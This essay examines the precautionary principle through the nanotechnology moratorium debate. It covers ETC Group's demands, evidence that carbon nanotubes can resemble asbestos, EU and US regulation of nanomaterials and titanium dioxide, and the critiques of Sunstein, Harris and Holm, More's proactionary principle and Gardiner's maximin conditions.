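ETC Group's *No Small Matter!* (2002) made the campaign's first call, addressed to the heads of state about to meet in Johannesburg for a summit on sustainable development. ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003), an 80-page report published the following January, repeated the call and added a separate demand about molecular manufacturing. In April, ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003) changed the demand about nanomaterials.

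| | Nanomaterials | Molecular manufacturing | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2002 | No commercial production of new ones | No demand | Not stated, though the campaigners also wanted a global evaluation |
| January 2003 | As in 2002 | No work, "even in the laboratory" | For molecular manufacturing, "broad societal understanding and assessment" |
| April 2003 | No laboratory use of synthetic nanoparticles. Governments should "urgently consider" halting products that reach the skin, lungs or gut | No separate demand | Governments adopt agreed "best practices" for laboratories |

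Taipei Times (2003) compared the group's reports to Microsoft software because each release was compatible with the last but added new features. But the April version said the 2002 call had covered laboratories as well as new products, when the 2002 text had asked only for a commercial halt. By November 2004, according to GMWatch (2004), the campaigners were again describing the 2002 call as being about commercialisation.

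The April demand also didn't fit the reason given for it. Pat Mooney, the group's executive director, argued in ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) that a mandatory halt was the only reasonable policy because consumers were already being exposed. But a halt in laboratories would not have removed sunscreen from the shops. It did make some sense for laboratory staff, who handled loose particles with widely varying precautions. Some institutions had no rules for making nanoparticles, others required surgical masks, and at least one told its workers to take the same care as with HIV.

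Critics objected that nobody could show nanoparticles were safe if laboratories could not test them. The campaigners replied that the halt could be short, since scientists only had to agree on safe working methods and governments to adopt them. This reasonable answer gave the laboratory halt an achievable end. The January report had set a much harder standard for new technologies in general, saying that it takes "a full human generation" to understand their effects. A commercial halt held to that standard could have lasted until the late 2020s.

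The campaigners also gave no measurable condition for ending the halt on molecular manufacturing. They did not say who would decide when society understood the technology well enough, or whether a computer simulation counted as laboratory work.

Opponents often treated the two proposed halts as one. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* accused Mooney of wanting a comprehensive global moratorium on nanotechnology, then quoted the narrower wording. Semiconductor Digest, a trade publication, distinguished between them. The campaigners did later ask for more, and a page by the ETC Group calls for a moratorium on releasing or selling nanomaterials and bans on self-assembling nanomaterials and nanoscale patents. In self-assembly, molecules move around in a liquid or gas until they settle into a stable structure, as soap molecules do in water. A ban on it would cover much harmless chemistry.

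### Missing tests and missing regulators

The strongest argument for a halt was that nanomaterials had barely been tested. Vicki Colvin, who directed a centre for environmental nanotechnology at Rice University in Texas, reported finding no toxicology studies devoted to synthetic nanomaterials in a field that produced more than 12,000 citations a year. In March 2002 her colleague Mark Wiesner told the EPA that nanoparticles accumulated in the organs of laboratory animals and that living cells absorbed them. He asked whether carbon nanotubes would be "the next best thing to sliced bread or the next asbestos".

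There were physical reasons to expect small particles to behave differently from large ones. A powder's surface area per gram is inversely proportional to the diameter of its particles, so particles 10 nanometres across have 100 times as much surface as the same weight of particles 1,000 nanometres across. Chemical reactions happen at the surface, which is why manufacturers wanted small particles for catalysts, and why a substance that does nothing in the body as a coarse powder might do harm as a fine one.

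By April 2003, three studies had tested carbon nanotubes in animals' lungs, and their results disagreed. Researchers in Warsaw found no sign of danger in guinea pigs after four weeks. A NASA team found the tubes more toxic than quartz dust, which causes the lung disease silicosis. DuPont's laboratory found them less toxic than quartz, with effects that seemed to fade after two months. All three teams put the nanotubes directly into the animals' windpipes, because inhalation tests use a lot of material and nanotubes could cost $750 a gram. None followed the animals for longer than 90 days.

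Sunscreen was an example of the gap in regulation. Titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint, is transparent as nanoparticles but still blocks ultraviolet light. In 1997 researchers from Oxford and Montreal extracted such particles from shop-bought sunscreens and found that, when exposed to light, the particles damaged the DNA of human cells. Some manufacturers had begun to coat the particles to prevent this damage, but nobody required them to.

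The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had noticed the change in size. The transparent form no longer fitted the agency's definition of an opaque sunblock, so the FDA dropped opacity from the definition and treated the particles as a grade of the ingredient it had already approved. It said it knew of no evidence of a safety concern. This approach counted the absence of studies in the product's favour.

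The campaigners recognised this reasoning from the dispute over GM crops. Under their earlier name, RAFI, they had campaigned against genetically engineered seeds and nicknamed sterile-seed technology "Terminator". Regulators had accepted many GM foods as "substantially equivalent" to conventional ones after comparing a limited number of nutrients and toxins. The campaigners accused companies of calling their products new to get patents and familiar to avoid tests. The complaint is stronger for nanoparticles than for GM food, since people bought the particles because their size had changed their properties.

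The third ground was corporate control. ETC Group argued that industrial revolutions since the Renaissance had enriched the owners of new machines and at first made many other people poorer, and that patents on nanoscale materials would do the same. It wanted a new treaty to evaluate technologies and a UN centre to monitor corporations. A moratorium is a poor remedy for this problem, because a halt until safety tests were complete would not change who owned the patents, even on nanotubes that passed every test.

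### The Prince and the headlines

In April 2003, British newspapers ran grey goo headlines reporting that the Prince of Wales, now King Charles III, was worried about nanotechnology. ETC Group's *Nanotech and the Precautionary Prince* (2003) confirms that he had ordered several copies of *The Big Down*, though he had not spoken to the campaigners. Only four of the 80 pages in *The Big Down* were about molecular manufacturing.

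Charles wrote in the *Independent on Sunday* in July 2004 that he had never used the phrase "grey goo" and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. He raised a much more ordinary concern, quoting a retired engineering professor who thought nanotechnology might produce upsets like thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960.

The merger of the two fears brought the campaigners more attention than their reports on lung toxicology could have, and it let defenders of the industry dismiss the Prince's concerns as pulp fiction. The campaigners had contributed to the confusion, because *The Big Down* treated nanoparticles and self-copying machines as steps in a single progression towards control of the atom, which they called "atomtechnology".

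The same mistake recurred in 2006. About 100 people in Germany fell ill after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and the campaigners renewed their call for a moratorium. Germany's risk assessment institute then found that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

### "Strict" and "active" precaution

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix had founded in the United States to study molecular manufacturing, answered the campaigners within days. Its *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* (2003) warned, as Kurzweil had, that a global halt would drive research underground, and added that a halt could create a black market. The center agreed with the campaigners on many points, including the need to share the benefits widely, but objected to treating biotechnology, nanomaterials and molecular manufacturing as one subject.

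A month earlier, Treder (2003), in *Applying the Precautionary Principle to Nanotechnology*, had distinguished two forms of the principle. The "strict form" requires inaction whenever action might pose a risk. Treder rejected it because almost all research carries some risk and inaction can be more dangerous than action. The "active form" requires people to look for less risky alternatives, use them when available, and take responsibility for the remaining risks.

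Treder's strict and active forms do not match the usual strong and weak versions of the principle. A strong version lets a developer go ahead after showing that the activity is safe, while Treder's strict form requires inaction whatever the evidence. His example of the strict form was the biologist Mae-Wan Ho, who wanted the makers of GM crops to prove them safe "beyond reasonable doubt". That is a severe burden of proof, but it is not a demand for inaction, so Treder made the position he was rejecting look less reasonable than it was. He cited the Rio Declaration for the active form, although Rio only stops governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay. The active form goes further by requiring people to compare all realistic options, including doing nothing, and choose the least dangerous.

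Treder listed three risks of not developing molecular manufacturing: some pressing problems might have no other solution, less responsible people might develop it instead, and nobody else would understand it well enough to respond when they did. He concluded that the safest option was "one and only one" development programme, whose factories people everywhere could use under built-in restrictions. He promised to retract the proposal if anyone found a fundamental flaw in it.

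### Would a single programme be safest?

Treder's case against prohibition also weakens his own proposal for a single programme. He argued that nobody could enforce a permanent global ban, because laboratories would develop the necessary methods for many legitimate purposes and no country would let a rival's army get the technology first. But a single programme also needs a global ban on all others. Governments shut out of it would have the same military reasons to start their own.

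He answered in part that most countries have less reason to cheat if they share in the products, and that the programme might need to hold off its rivals only until it succeeded. After that, however, its owners would have to indefinitely prevent anyone else from building unrestricted factories.

If each of five independent programmes has a 5% chance of letting a dangerous design escape or losing it to thieves, the chance that at least one fails is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). With a single programme, the chance is 5%. If the harms are comparable, a single programme is safer only if giving one organisation control of the technology adds less than about 18 percentage points of new risk, such as the risk that it uses the factories to dominate everyone else.

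Treder gave no estimate of that risk, but he and Phoenix later took it seriously. Their *Small Machines, Big Choices* lists "worldwide oppressive governance" among the dangers, alongside an arms race and global war, and proposes "some form of international regulation" as the remedy. The campaigners' question about who would own the technology applies more to a worldwide monopoly than to any sunscreen company.

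The restrictions would also be harder to maintain if the factories were widely distributed. According to GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, Drexler envisioned mature factories as small as a desktop. If millions of people had one, the restrictions would have to withstand everyone who tried to remove them, and one success might be enough to spread an unrestricted copy.

The proposal was also early. The center's press release said it was "too early to recommend specific actions" on molecular manufacturing, although Treder's paper had already recommended one. Fifteen years later, Umbrello and Baum wrote in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (2018) that the technology did not exist and might not be feasible. Treder was right to insist on counting the risks of inaction, but no rival developed the technology in two decades without a controlled programme. His comparison is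 a better argument for studying the technology and watching for progress than for a monopoly.

### The Royal Society's study

Lord Sainsbury, the British science minister, commissioned the study in June 2003. Corporate Watch (2004), which campaigns against large companies, suspected him of trying to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe. The engineer Ann Dowling chaired the working group, which took evidence from companies, campaigners and scientists for a year. The group also commissioned an opinion poll, in which only 29% of British adults said they had heard of nanotechnology.

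The Royal Society's working group judged that most of what people called nanotechnology posed no special danger. Computer chips with nanoscale features, and particles fixed in a plastic or a coating, release little that people could inhale or swallow. The group was concerned about "free" particles and tubes, which can move through air, water or the body, and it found real uncertainty about their risks.

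There was little direct evidence, so the scientists reasoned from better-known dusts. Studies of air pollution had linked fine particles to heart and lung disease, and work on quartz and asbestos had shown that a dust is dangerous if it has a large reactive surface or a long thin shape that the lungs cannot clear. The scientists expected workers to be more exposed than consumers. They noted that the EU's advisers had accepted nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen but wanted more data on zinc oxide, and that few tests had used damaged skin.

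The Royal Society's report gave self-replicating machines only brief attention. It found no evidence in the scientific literature that anyone could build them, and no interest in trying among mainstream scientists or companies, so it advised regulators to spend their effort elsewhere. The lack of published evidence is a good reason not to write regulations for such machines yet, though it does not prove that they are impossible.

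The working group rejected a general moratorium. It then recommended several precautions for free particles:

- Factories and laboratories should treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous, and keep them out of waste as far as possible.
- Nobody should release free nanoparticles into the environment, for example to clean polluted soil, until research shows that the likely benefits outweigh the risks.
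- An independent scientific committee should assess nanoparticle ingredients before companies use them in consumer products, and labels should list them.
- Regulators should treat a substance in nanoparticle form as a new chemical, even if they have already approved it in a larger form.

The ban on deliberate release is a moratorium in the strict sense, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the particles. The recommendation on consumer products would also keep new ingredients off the market until someone had checked them. So the scientists accepted much of what the campaigners wanted for new products but rejected what they wanted for laboratories. This helps explain why Corporate Watch read the study as a vindication. The scientists reached these positions by asking where people would be exposed to loose particles, which is a far better guide to danger than whether a product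 involves nanotechnology.

However, the government declined to fund the centre they had requested to study the toxicity of nanoparticles, at £5 million to £6 million a year for a decade. In 2007 its own science advisers found that it had spent an average of about £600,000 a year on the subject. The precaution was meant to last until there was evidence, and gathering that evidence required funding.

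### The American law of December 2003

The United States gave priority to promoting nanotechnology. President George W. Bush signed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act on 3 December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for research at five federal agencies, and required a programme to study ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns. It also provided for public discussion, for example through citizens' panels.

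Congress defined those concerns broadly, asking officials to consider, among other things, the possible use of nanotechnology "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity." But the act gave no agency new power over any product. If a study found a danger, the response would still depend on laws written for ordinary chemicals, drugs and pesticides.

British scientists had recommended rules without securing the money to find out whether they were needed, while the American law funded research but set no rules. According to ETC Group, the American programme had devoted 2.9% of its $710 million budget, or about $21 million, to the environment before the act, including beneficial uses. That was far more than Britain spent, so the American approach was better at producing evidence, although nobody had to act on the results.

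### Nanotubes and asbestos

The most important result came in May 2008, when Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues in Edinburgh published a study of carbon nanotubes in *Nature Nanotechnology*. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice. The lining of the abdomen resembles the lining around the lungs, where asbestos causes the cancer mesothelioma. Some mice received long, straight nanotubes and others short or tangled ones. For comparison, other mice received long asbestos, short asbestos or carbon black, the fine soot in car tyres.

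In mice, long nanotubes behaved like long asbestos fibres. They caused inflammation within a day and, within a week, granulomas, which are small clumps of immune cells around material the body cannot remove. Short and tangled tubes had little effect. This is probably because an immune cell clears a particle by engulfing it, and it cannot engulf a stiff fibre longer than about 15 or 20 micrometres.

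The researchers did not show that the mice developed cancer, or that people could inhale enough long fibres for them to reach the lining of the lungs, but the study confirmed that Wiesner had asked the right question in 2002. It also corrected the campaigners, who had heard from the toxicologist Vyvyan Howard that size seemed to matter much more than composition. The danger of nanotubes depended on their length and stiffness, and the harmful ones were dangerous partly because they were 20,000 nanometres long. A moratorium on "nanoparticles" would have treated the straight tubes and the tangled ones alike.

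One of the authors, Anthony Seaton, had served on the Royal Society's working group. He also contributed to the Responsible Nano Forum's *A beacon or just a landmark?* (2009), a collection of reflections on the group's study five years after it was published.

Other bodies followed the Edinburgh result with specific measures. In 2013 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health recommended limiting workers' exposure to carbon nanotubes to one microgram per cubic metre of air, about the lowest amount its method could reliably measure. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of long, rigid nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the rest. In 2022 the risk committee of the EU's chemicals agency recommended treating multi-walled tubes above a certain length and thickness as presumed human carcinogens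 when inhaled.

### Rules for cosmetics and chemicals

European legislators took up the campaigners' complaint about sunscreen in a 2009 cosmetics regulation, which has applied since July 2013. Companies must mark each nanomaterial with the word "nano" in the ingredient list. They need approval before using one as a colour, preservative or sunscreen filter, and must give the European Commission six months' notice before selling products that contain most other nanomaterials. The regulation covers only manufactured materials that do not dissolve or break down in the body, so it leaves out many harmless small droplets.

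The Commission allowed nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen at up to 25% of the product. Its scientific advisers found that the particles hardly get through healthy skin, contrary to Howard's prediction that particles this small would enter the body that way. They were more concerned about the lungs, so the Commission excluded sprays that people might inhale.

Chemicals law took longer to change. REACH, the EU's general system for registering chemicals, began in 2007 without separate requirements for nanomaterials. Companies did not have to describe each nanoscale form of a registered substance and supply data on its safety until January 2020, 18 years after the campaigners' first call. Registration starts at one tonne a year, although the Royal Society's group had asked for lower thresholds. A company could sell almost 10,000 packets of nanotubes a year, each weighing 100 grams, without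 reaching that amount.

In the United States, the EPA regulated nanomaterials according to their molecular structure. It decided in 2008 that a nanoscale version of a listed chemical is not a new chemical if its molecules are the same, but that carbon nanotubes are new because their atoms are arranged differently from those in graphite. Nanotube makers must therefore notify the agency before production, and it can set conditions. Nanoscale titanium dioxide got no such review. In 2017 the EPA required a one-time report on existing nanoscale materials but did not restrict any of them.

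Voluntary measures filled some of the gap. O'Mathúna (2011), in *Taking a precautionary approach to nanotechnology*, points to the European Commission's non-binding code of conduct for nanotechnology research, which includes the precautionary principle. The code asked researchers to anticipate possible harm and take proportionate precautions.

### Titanium dioxide in food and in court

The EU's most drastic measure concerned titanium dioxide, which food manufacturers had used to whiten sweets, icing and chewing gum since the 1960s, long before the nanotechnology boom. Up to half of the particles by number in this additive, labelled E171, measure less than 100 nanometres, although nobody designed it as a nanomaterial.

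In 2017 French researchers reported early signs of tumour development in the colons of rats that had drunk water containing E171, and France suspended its use from January 2020. EFSA reviewed the evidence again in 2021 and found that the body absorbs very little of the pigment but that particles can accumulate. It could not rule out damage to DNA, so it could not set a safe daily amount. The EU banned E171 in food in early 2022, with six months for companies to adapt. Medicines remained exempt because many tablets contain it and replacing it would take time.

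Food agencies in Britain and Canada looked at much the same evidence and found no sufficient reason for a ban. In 2023 the joint expert committee of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency also saw no need to limit daily intake. The disagreement was partly about data, since some of the worrying studies used pure nanoparticles or dispersed them in ways unlike those in food. It was also about the burden of proof. European law requires evidence that an additive is safe, so EFSA's uncertainty was enough to end the approval, even without proof that anyone had been harmed. The pigment adds colour but no nutrition, so little would be lost if the ban proved mistaken.

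In a separate decision in 2019, the European Commission classified titanium dioxide powder as a suspected cause of cancer when inhaled, relying mainly on an old study in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing very large amounts. Manufacturers sued, and in November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification, finding that the Commission's expert advisers had made a serious error in working out how far the dust had overloaded the rats' lungs. The Court of Justice rejected appeals by France and the Commission in August 2025.

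That ruling did not affect the ban on E171. To classify a substance as a carcinogen, officials need sound evidence that the substance itself causes cancer, and they could not use precaution to make up for missing evidence. But a food additive loses its approval when its safety is in doubt. Titanium dioxide could therefore be sold as a powder without a cancer warning and still be banned in cake icing.

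### Did the warning change what companies sold?

The campaign changed fairly little in its first decade. No government adopted the general moratorium, sunscreens with nanoparticles stayed on sale, and manufacturers kept expanding production of carbon nanotubes, which are now used in large quantities in lithium-ion batteries. Warnings about sunscreen probably encouraged manufacturers to coat their particles, but some had begun to do so before the campaign.

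The clearest effects on products came later and in Europe. In 2024 the European Commission prohibited nanoscale copper, silver, gold and platinum, and several related ingredients, in cosmetics because its advisers could not establish that they were safe. Companies could not introduce new products containing them after 1 February 2025, and shops had to stop selling existing ones by 1 November. Under that rule a lack of evidence counted against the product, as the campaigners had wanted in 2002. But in July 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the separate advance notice for cosmetics with nanomaterials, as part of a plan to reduce paperwork.

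The warning mattered sooner in workplaces, because employers could add ventilation and masks without waiting for a law. The change was again in how materials were handled, and it is hard to measure. NIOSH's 2011 limits for titanium dioxide dust are eight times stricter for the finest particles than for larger ones. A US Army review had recommended the same ratio before the campaign took it up.

None of this shows that a general halt would have been better. Confirmed injuries from manufactured nanomaterials are rare. The most serious report, published in 2009, described seven women who developed lung disease while working in a poorly ventilated print workshop in China. Two of them died, but other toxicologists doubted that nanoparticles were the main cause. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so the low count is weaker evidence of safety for nanotubes, which can resemble asbestos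 fibres, than for sunscreen. A commercial halt lasting until the EU required data in 2020 would have stopped many products to guard against a danger that turned out to lie mainly in one kind of fibre. The Royal Society's narrower measures would have covered that fibre from the start if governments had made them binding and paid for the tests.

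## The proactionary principle and the charge that precaution defeats itself

Several critics thought the precautionary principle would always have drawbacks like those of a general halt on nanomaterials. Some went further and argued that it defeats itself, because precautions are risky too.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made an influential early version of the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error, in which people try something, see what goes wrong and correct it, with what he called "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He thought trial without error made people less safe, because the same product often causes some harms and prevents others. For example, a society that refuses every vaccine with side effects gives up protection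 against the diseases those vaccines prevent.

Wildavsky also distinguished anticipation, which means preventing particular dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers that nobody predicted. Anticipation works well against familiar hazards, but when nobody knows which of many possible dangers will appear, a government can easily spend money preventing the wrong ones. He therefore preferred to build up wealth, knowledge and spare capacity, which help in almost any emergency.

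The political philosopher Robert Goodin had already raised the main difficulty in a 1980 article against nuclear power. He argued that trial and error is suitable only when errors are small and people can quickly notice and correct them. Wildavsky answered that many small trials reveal errors before they grow. StarLink maize fits that answer fairly well, since it did little or no harm before tests detected it and the recalls began, but an escaped replicator would meet none of Goodin's conditions.

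### Harris and Holm's paradox

In 1999 the philosophers Søren Holm and John Harris wrote in *Nature* that the precautionary principle would stifle discovery. *Extending Human Lifespan and the Precautionary Paradox* (Harris and Holm 2002) gives their full argument. The philosopher Walter Glannon had argued that people should pause before using life-extending treatments widely, because of the possible genetic side effects. Harris and Holm replied that people would die during the pause of diseases that the research might have cured. They called this "the paradox of precaution", because the pause would cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

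Their second argument was that precaution prevents people from getting the evidence that would make it unnecessary. Before anyone had made a GM plant, theoretical models suggested possible harms, and there were no data to confirm or refute them. A rule against any threat of harm would have banned commercial planting, large and small field trials, and even growing the plants in a laboratory, so nobody could have found out whether the models were right.

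Harris and Holm called the version they attacked "fairly weak", but it requires measures that "effectively prevent the possibility of harm" even when harm is unlikely. The Rio Declaration does not require such measures. Per Sandin similarly argued in *A Paradox Out of Context* (2006) that the paradox disappears once someone specifies the threat, the evidence and the response. In *Reply to Sandin*, Holm answered that even a rule requiring "a reasonable scientific foundation" would have blocked the first GM plant, because extrapolation was a reasonable foundation when so little was known.

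The history of genetic engineering favours Sandin. The scientists at Asilomar faced almost exactly this problem, and they resumed their experiments in stages, with containment matched to the suspected danger. The regress stops at the first experiment whose failure would be tolerable. If even the smallest experiment could release something that multiplies without limit, no such experiment exists. Harris and Holm are then right that a strong version of the precautionary principle would end the research, though ending it is also easiest to defend in that case.

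Holm thought Rio's wording was incoherent as well, because nobody can know that a measure is cost-effective while the science is so uncertain. But officials often know what a measure costs and roughly how much exposure it prevents, so they can choose the cheapest way to reduce exposure before anyone knows how dangerous the exposure is.

### Sunstein's argument about paralysis

The American law professor Cass Sunstein made the best-known form of the charge. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepted the weak versions and found the European Commission's guidelines generally sensible. He attacked a strong version that requires officials to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The risk only has to be scientifically plausible. His argument runs as follows:

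1. The strong version forbids any course of action that creates such a risk.
2. In the cases people argue about, every available course creates such a risk, including doing nothing.
3. The strong version therefore forbids every available course and cannot help anyone choose between them.

Sunstein supported the second premise by describing two ways regulation can cause harm. It can deprive people of benefits, as when slow approval keeps a useful drug from patients. It can also lead people to replace one hazard with another. For example, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that strict limits on arsenic in tap water would be so expensive that some local water systems would close, leaving people to drink from more contaminated private wells.

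India's decision on Bt brinjal, an aubergine with a gene for an insecticidal protein, shows how the argument applies to a crop. Indian farmers spray aubergines heavily against a caterpillar that bores into the fruit. The national regulator cleared the GM variety in October 2009, but in February 2010 the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, imposed a moratorium until independent studies had established its safety. Approval might harm consumers and wild relatives of the plant, while refusal meant that farmers would go on handling large amounts of insecticide and that residues would remain on food. Both risks were scientifically plausible, so Sunstein's strong version of the principle forbids both approval and refusal. A compromise, such as approval for a few districts, would carry a little of each risk, so it would be forbidden too.

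Ramesh was not paralysed, because he applied the principle only to the new crop. Many defenders would do the same and reject Sunstein's first premise. The Wingspread Statement concerns "an activity" that has a proponent, which does not naturally describe a government's refusal. This reading makes the principle consistent, but its supporters must explain why harm from a new seed should count for more than equal harm from an old spray. They could answer that people have had longer to discover what is wrong with the spray. That is a fair reason for extra testing of the seed, but it is weaker when the old hazard is already known to be serious, as pesticide poisoning is. Bangladesh approved the same kind of aubergine in 2013, and a randomised trial there later found that farmers who grew it had higher yields and used less pesticide.

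Another reply is to raise the thresholds until the second premise fails. For instance, a principle that covered only irreversible ecological damage might apply to the spread of the gene into wild plants but not to spraying. The rule would then give a definite answer, though perhaps a bad one. Sunstein's argument therefore succeeds against the version he defined but does not refute most official versions. He thought the Cartagena Protocol seemed to adopt a strong version, but its article on import decisions allows a government to act under uncertainty without requiring it to.

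Sunstein also wanted to explain why so many people find guidance in a principle that he thought gave none. He argued that they notice only some of the risks, which makes a genetically engineered crop more alarming to them than a familiar pesticide. People mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain, and they tend to think of nature as benign. They also overestimate dangers that come easily to mind, neglect how unlikely a disaster is, and overlook the side effects of regulation.

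In 2003 Sunstein offered no replacement for the principle. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) recommended balancing costs against benefits. That requires some estimate of how likely the harm is, which people often lack when they turn to precaution.

### More's proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as a replacement for the precautionary principle. More chaired the Extropy Institute, an American group that hoped to overcome human limits, including ageing, through technology. The idea came out of the institute's Vital Progress Summit in February 2004, and the first version dates from that May, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Proactionary Principle* (2004). The summit's keynote participants included Ray Kurzweil, Gregory Stock and Robert Freitas, who had called for a moratorium on self-feeding replicators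 four years earlier.

In *The Proactionary Principle*, More began from the claim that people's freedom to innovate is "highly valuable, even critical, to humanity". He kept revising the principle's components.

| Version | Components | Content or main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 7 | Those who want restrictions bear the burden of proof. Judge risks by science and not popular opinion. Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. Treat natural and technological risks alike. Count lost opportunities. Keep restrictions proportionate. Rank the remaining risks by a list of priorities |
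| July 2005 | 10, though the introduction announces nine | Adds openness to everyone affected, simple methods, and a trigger for reviewing each decision |
| November 2005 | 10 | Merges two rules about priorities. Adds respect for people's different values and trade-offs |
| 2013 | 5 | Groups the rules under broader headings and moves the burden of proof to a preamble. Adds restitution by those who cause harm |

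The two most important rules appear in every version of the principle. People who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof, and officials should consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". The first rule reverses the Wingspread Statement's burden of proof. When nobody has good evidence either way, an activity that would stop under the Wingspread Statement would continue under More's principle.

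Much of the rest is less controversial and overlaps with the European Commission's guidelines. The review trigger that More added in the July 2005 version would have been useful in Europe in 1999, when ministers halted GM approvals without setting a date to review the evidence.

### Gene therapy and other examples

More's main complaint was that precaution prevents people from learning by experiment. In a 2006 article, he described it as an armchair approach that expects people to work everything out before they do anything. A proactionary approach to oil drilling would give engineers more freedom to learn as they went, as they did with hydraulic fracturing. Holbrook and Briggle recount that engineers in the 1940s had promising earlier results but no certainty. In 1949 the engineers treated 332 wells, and average production rose by 75%. Each trial involved one well, so a failure would usually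 be local, although engineers who measured only production would not learn much about wider environmental effects.

More (2010) also cited the death of Jesse Gelsinger, 18, in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. Gelsinger had a liver disorder that he was controlling with drugs and diet. More argued that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) overreacted and set the field back by years, when it could have required better informed consent and more safeguards "without halting all research".

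In January 2000 the FDA suspended only the university's own gene therapy trials, after inspectors found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules and failed to report earlier side effects properly. The consent form had not mentioned that monkeys had died after similar treatment. More's proposed remedy, better consent forms, addressed a real fault, but a regulator could hardly rely on researchers who had withheld this information to write them. He had a stronger point about the wider field, which did lose momentum after the death.

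Work continued elsewhere, and in April 2000 French doctors reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of infants with a severe inherited disorder. From 2002, several treated children developed leukaemia because the virus carrying the new gene had switched on a cancer gene. Doctors learned about both the benefit and the danger by treating patients, as More would expect. They could also limit the damage by stopping treatment when the first cancers appeared, because each error affected one child and did not spread.

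More's example of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that insects spread in Latin America, is weaker. He wrote that it killed 50,000 people a year and that precaution might block the release of genetically modified insects and bacteria to fight it. By the mid-2000s, however, health officials estimated that the toll had fallen to roughly 12,500 a year, mainly because governments had sprayed houses and screened donated blood. A ban on the modified insects would still have done harm, but much less than More's figure implies. Under his own principle, decision-makers should consider all reasonable alternatives, which would include spraying and screening.

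### A first failure that nobody can undo

The 2013 version, in More's chapter for *The Transhumanist Reader*, discusses human extinction directly. He thought people should talk about the danger without becoming obsessed by it, and that stopping progress to eliminate risk is itself risky. He wrote that if some groups try to make enhanced pathogens, others had better develop faster ways to identify and defeat them.

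Suppose a laboratory wants to make the first mirror bacterium. More's rule puts the burden of proof on objectors, who must show a significant probability of harm. They have theoretical reasons for concern but no accident to point to, and More never says whether a chance of one in a thousand is significant. His list of priorities favours the laboratory by ranking immediate threats above remote ones and proven threats above hypothetical ones, but it favours the objectors by ranking irreversible effects above temporary ones. He gives no way to weigh these considerations against each other.

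The proactionary principle also relies on correcting harm after it happens. Producers compensate the people they harm, officials revise their decisions, and limited experiments replace general bans. None of this helps if a limited experiment causes the catastrophe. Someone could still use the principle to justify a ban, because Max More discounts a harm only as far as people can adapt to it, and people cannot adapt to extinction. But they would first have to prove that extinction was likely enough, so by default the experiment may proceed.

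Max More objected in 2006 that enforcing Bill Joy's relinquishment would require terrifying powers of inspection. That is a serious drawback when thousands of companies are doing the forbidden work, but a much smaller one for mirror bacteria, which no group is known to be making.

### When avoiding the worst outcome is rational

Sunstein explained the appeal of precaution by noting that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1% chance of losing $1,980, although the gamble's expected loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80. He did not think this preference could justify the strong version of the principle, because the same dislike of disasters would apply to disasters that regulation causes.

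Stephen Gardiner, an environmental philosopher, gave a more favourable answer in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Gardiner asked when it is reasonable to ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. Three of his conditions come from the political philosopher John Rawls, and he added the last himself:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
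- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic, which excludes mere fantasies.

A made-up crop decision shows how maximin differs from expected value. If a government refuses a pest-resistant crop, there is a 10% chance, spread evenly over ten years, that a pest will destroy a harvest and 2,000 people will die. The expected toll of refusing is therefore 200 deaths. The new crop would remove that danger but has a small chance of poisoning the food supply. A government that uses expected value permits the crop if it would cause fewer than 200 deaths on average, while one that uses maximin permits it if its worst case is fewer than 2,000 deaths.

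| Chance of poisoning | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths if permitted | By expected value | By maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 | Permit | Refuse |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | Permit | Permit |
| 25% | 1,000 | 250 | Refuse | Permit |

In the first two rows, nobody can withdraw the crop once it has spread. In the last two, officials can recall it after the first illnesses, which caps the deaths at 1,000. Changing the probability reverses the expected-value decision but not the maximin one. The maximin decision reverses when the crop can be recalled, because the worst case of approving it is then less bad than the worst case of refusing it. In the last row, maximin is the less cautious rule, since it allows the crop despite a one in four chance of killing 1,000 people.

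The example fails Gardiner's first condition if the probabilities are known. But if experts can say only that the chance of a million deaths is between 0.001% and 1%, the expected toll is between 10 and 10,000. That could be lower or higher than the 200 deaths from refusing, so expected value gives no clear answer. Gardiner's first, third and fourth conditions now hold, but the second is doubtful because people threatened by famine care a great deal about what the crop could do for them. His rule fits best when the cautious option is tolerable, so it supports giving up mirror bacteria more clearly than giving up a crop that could prevent hunger.

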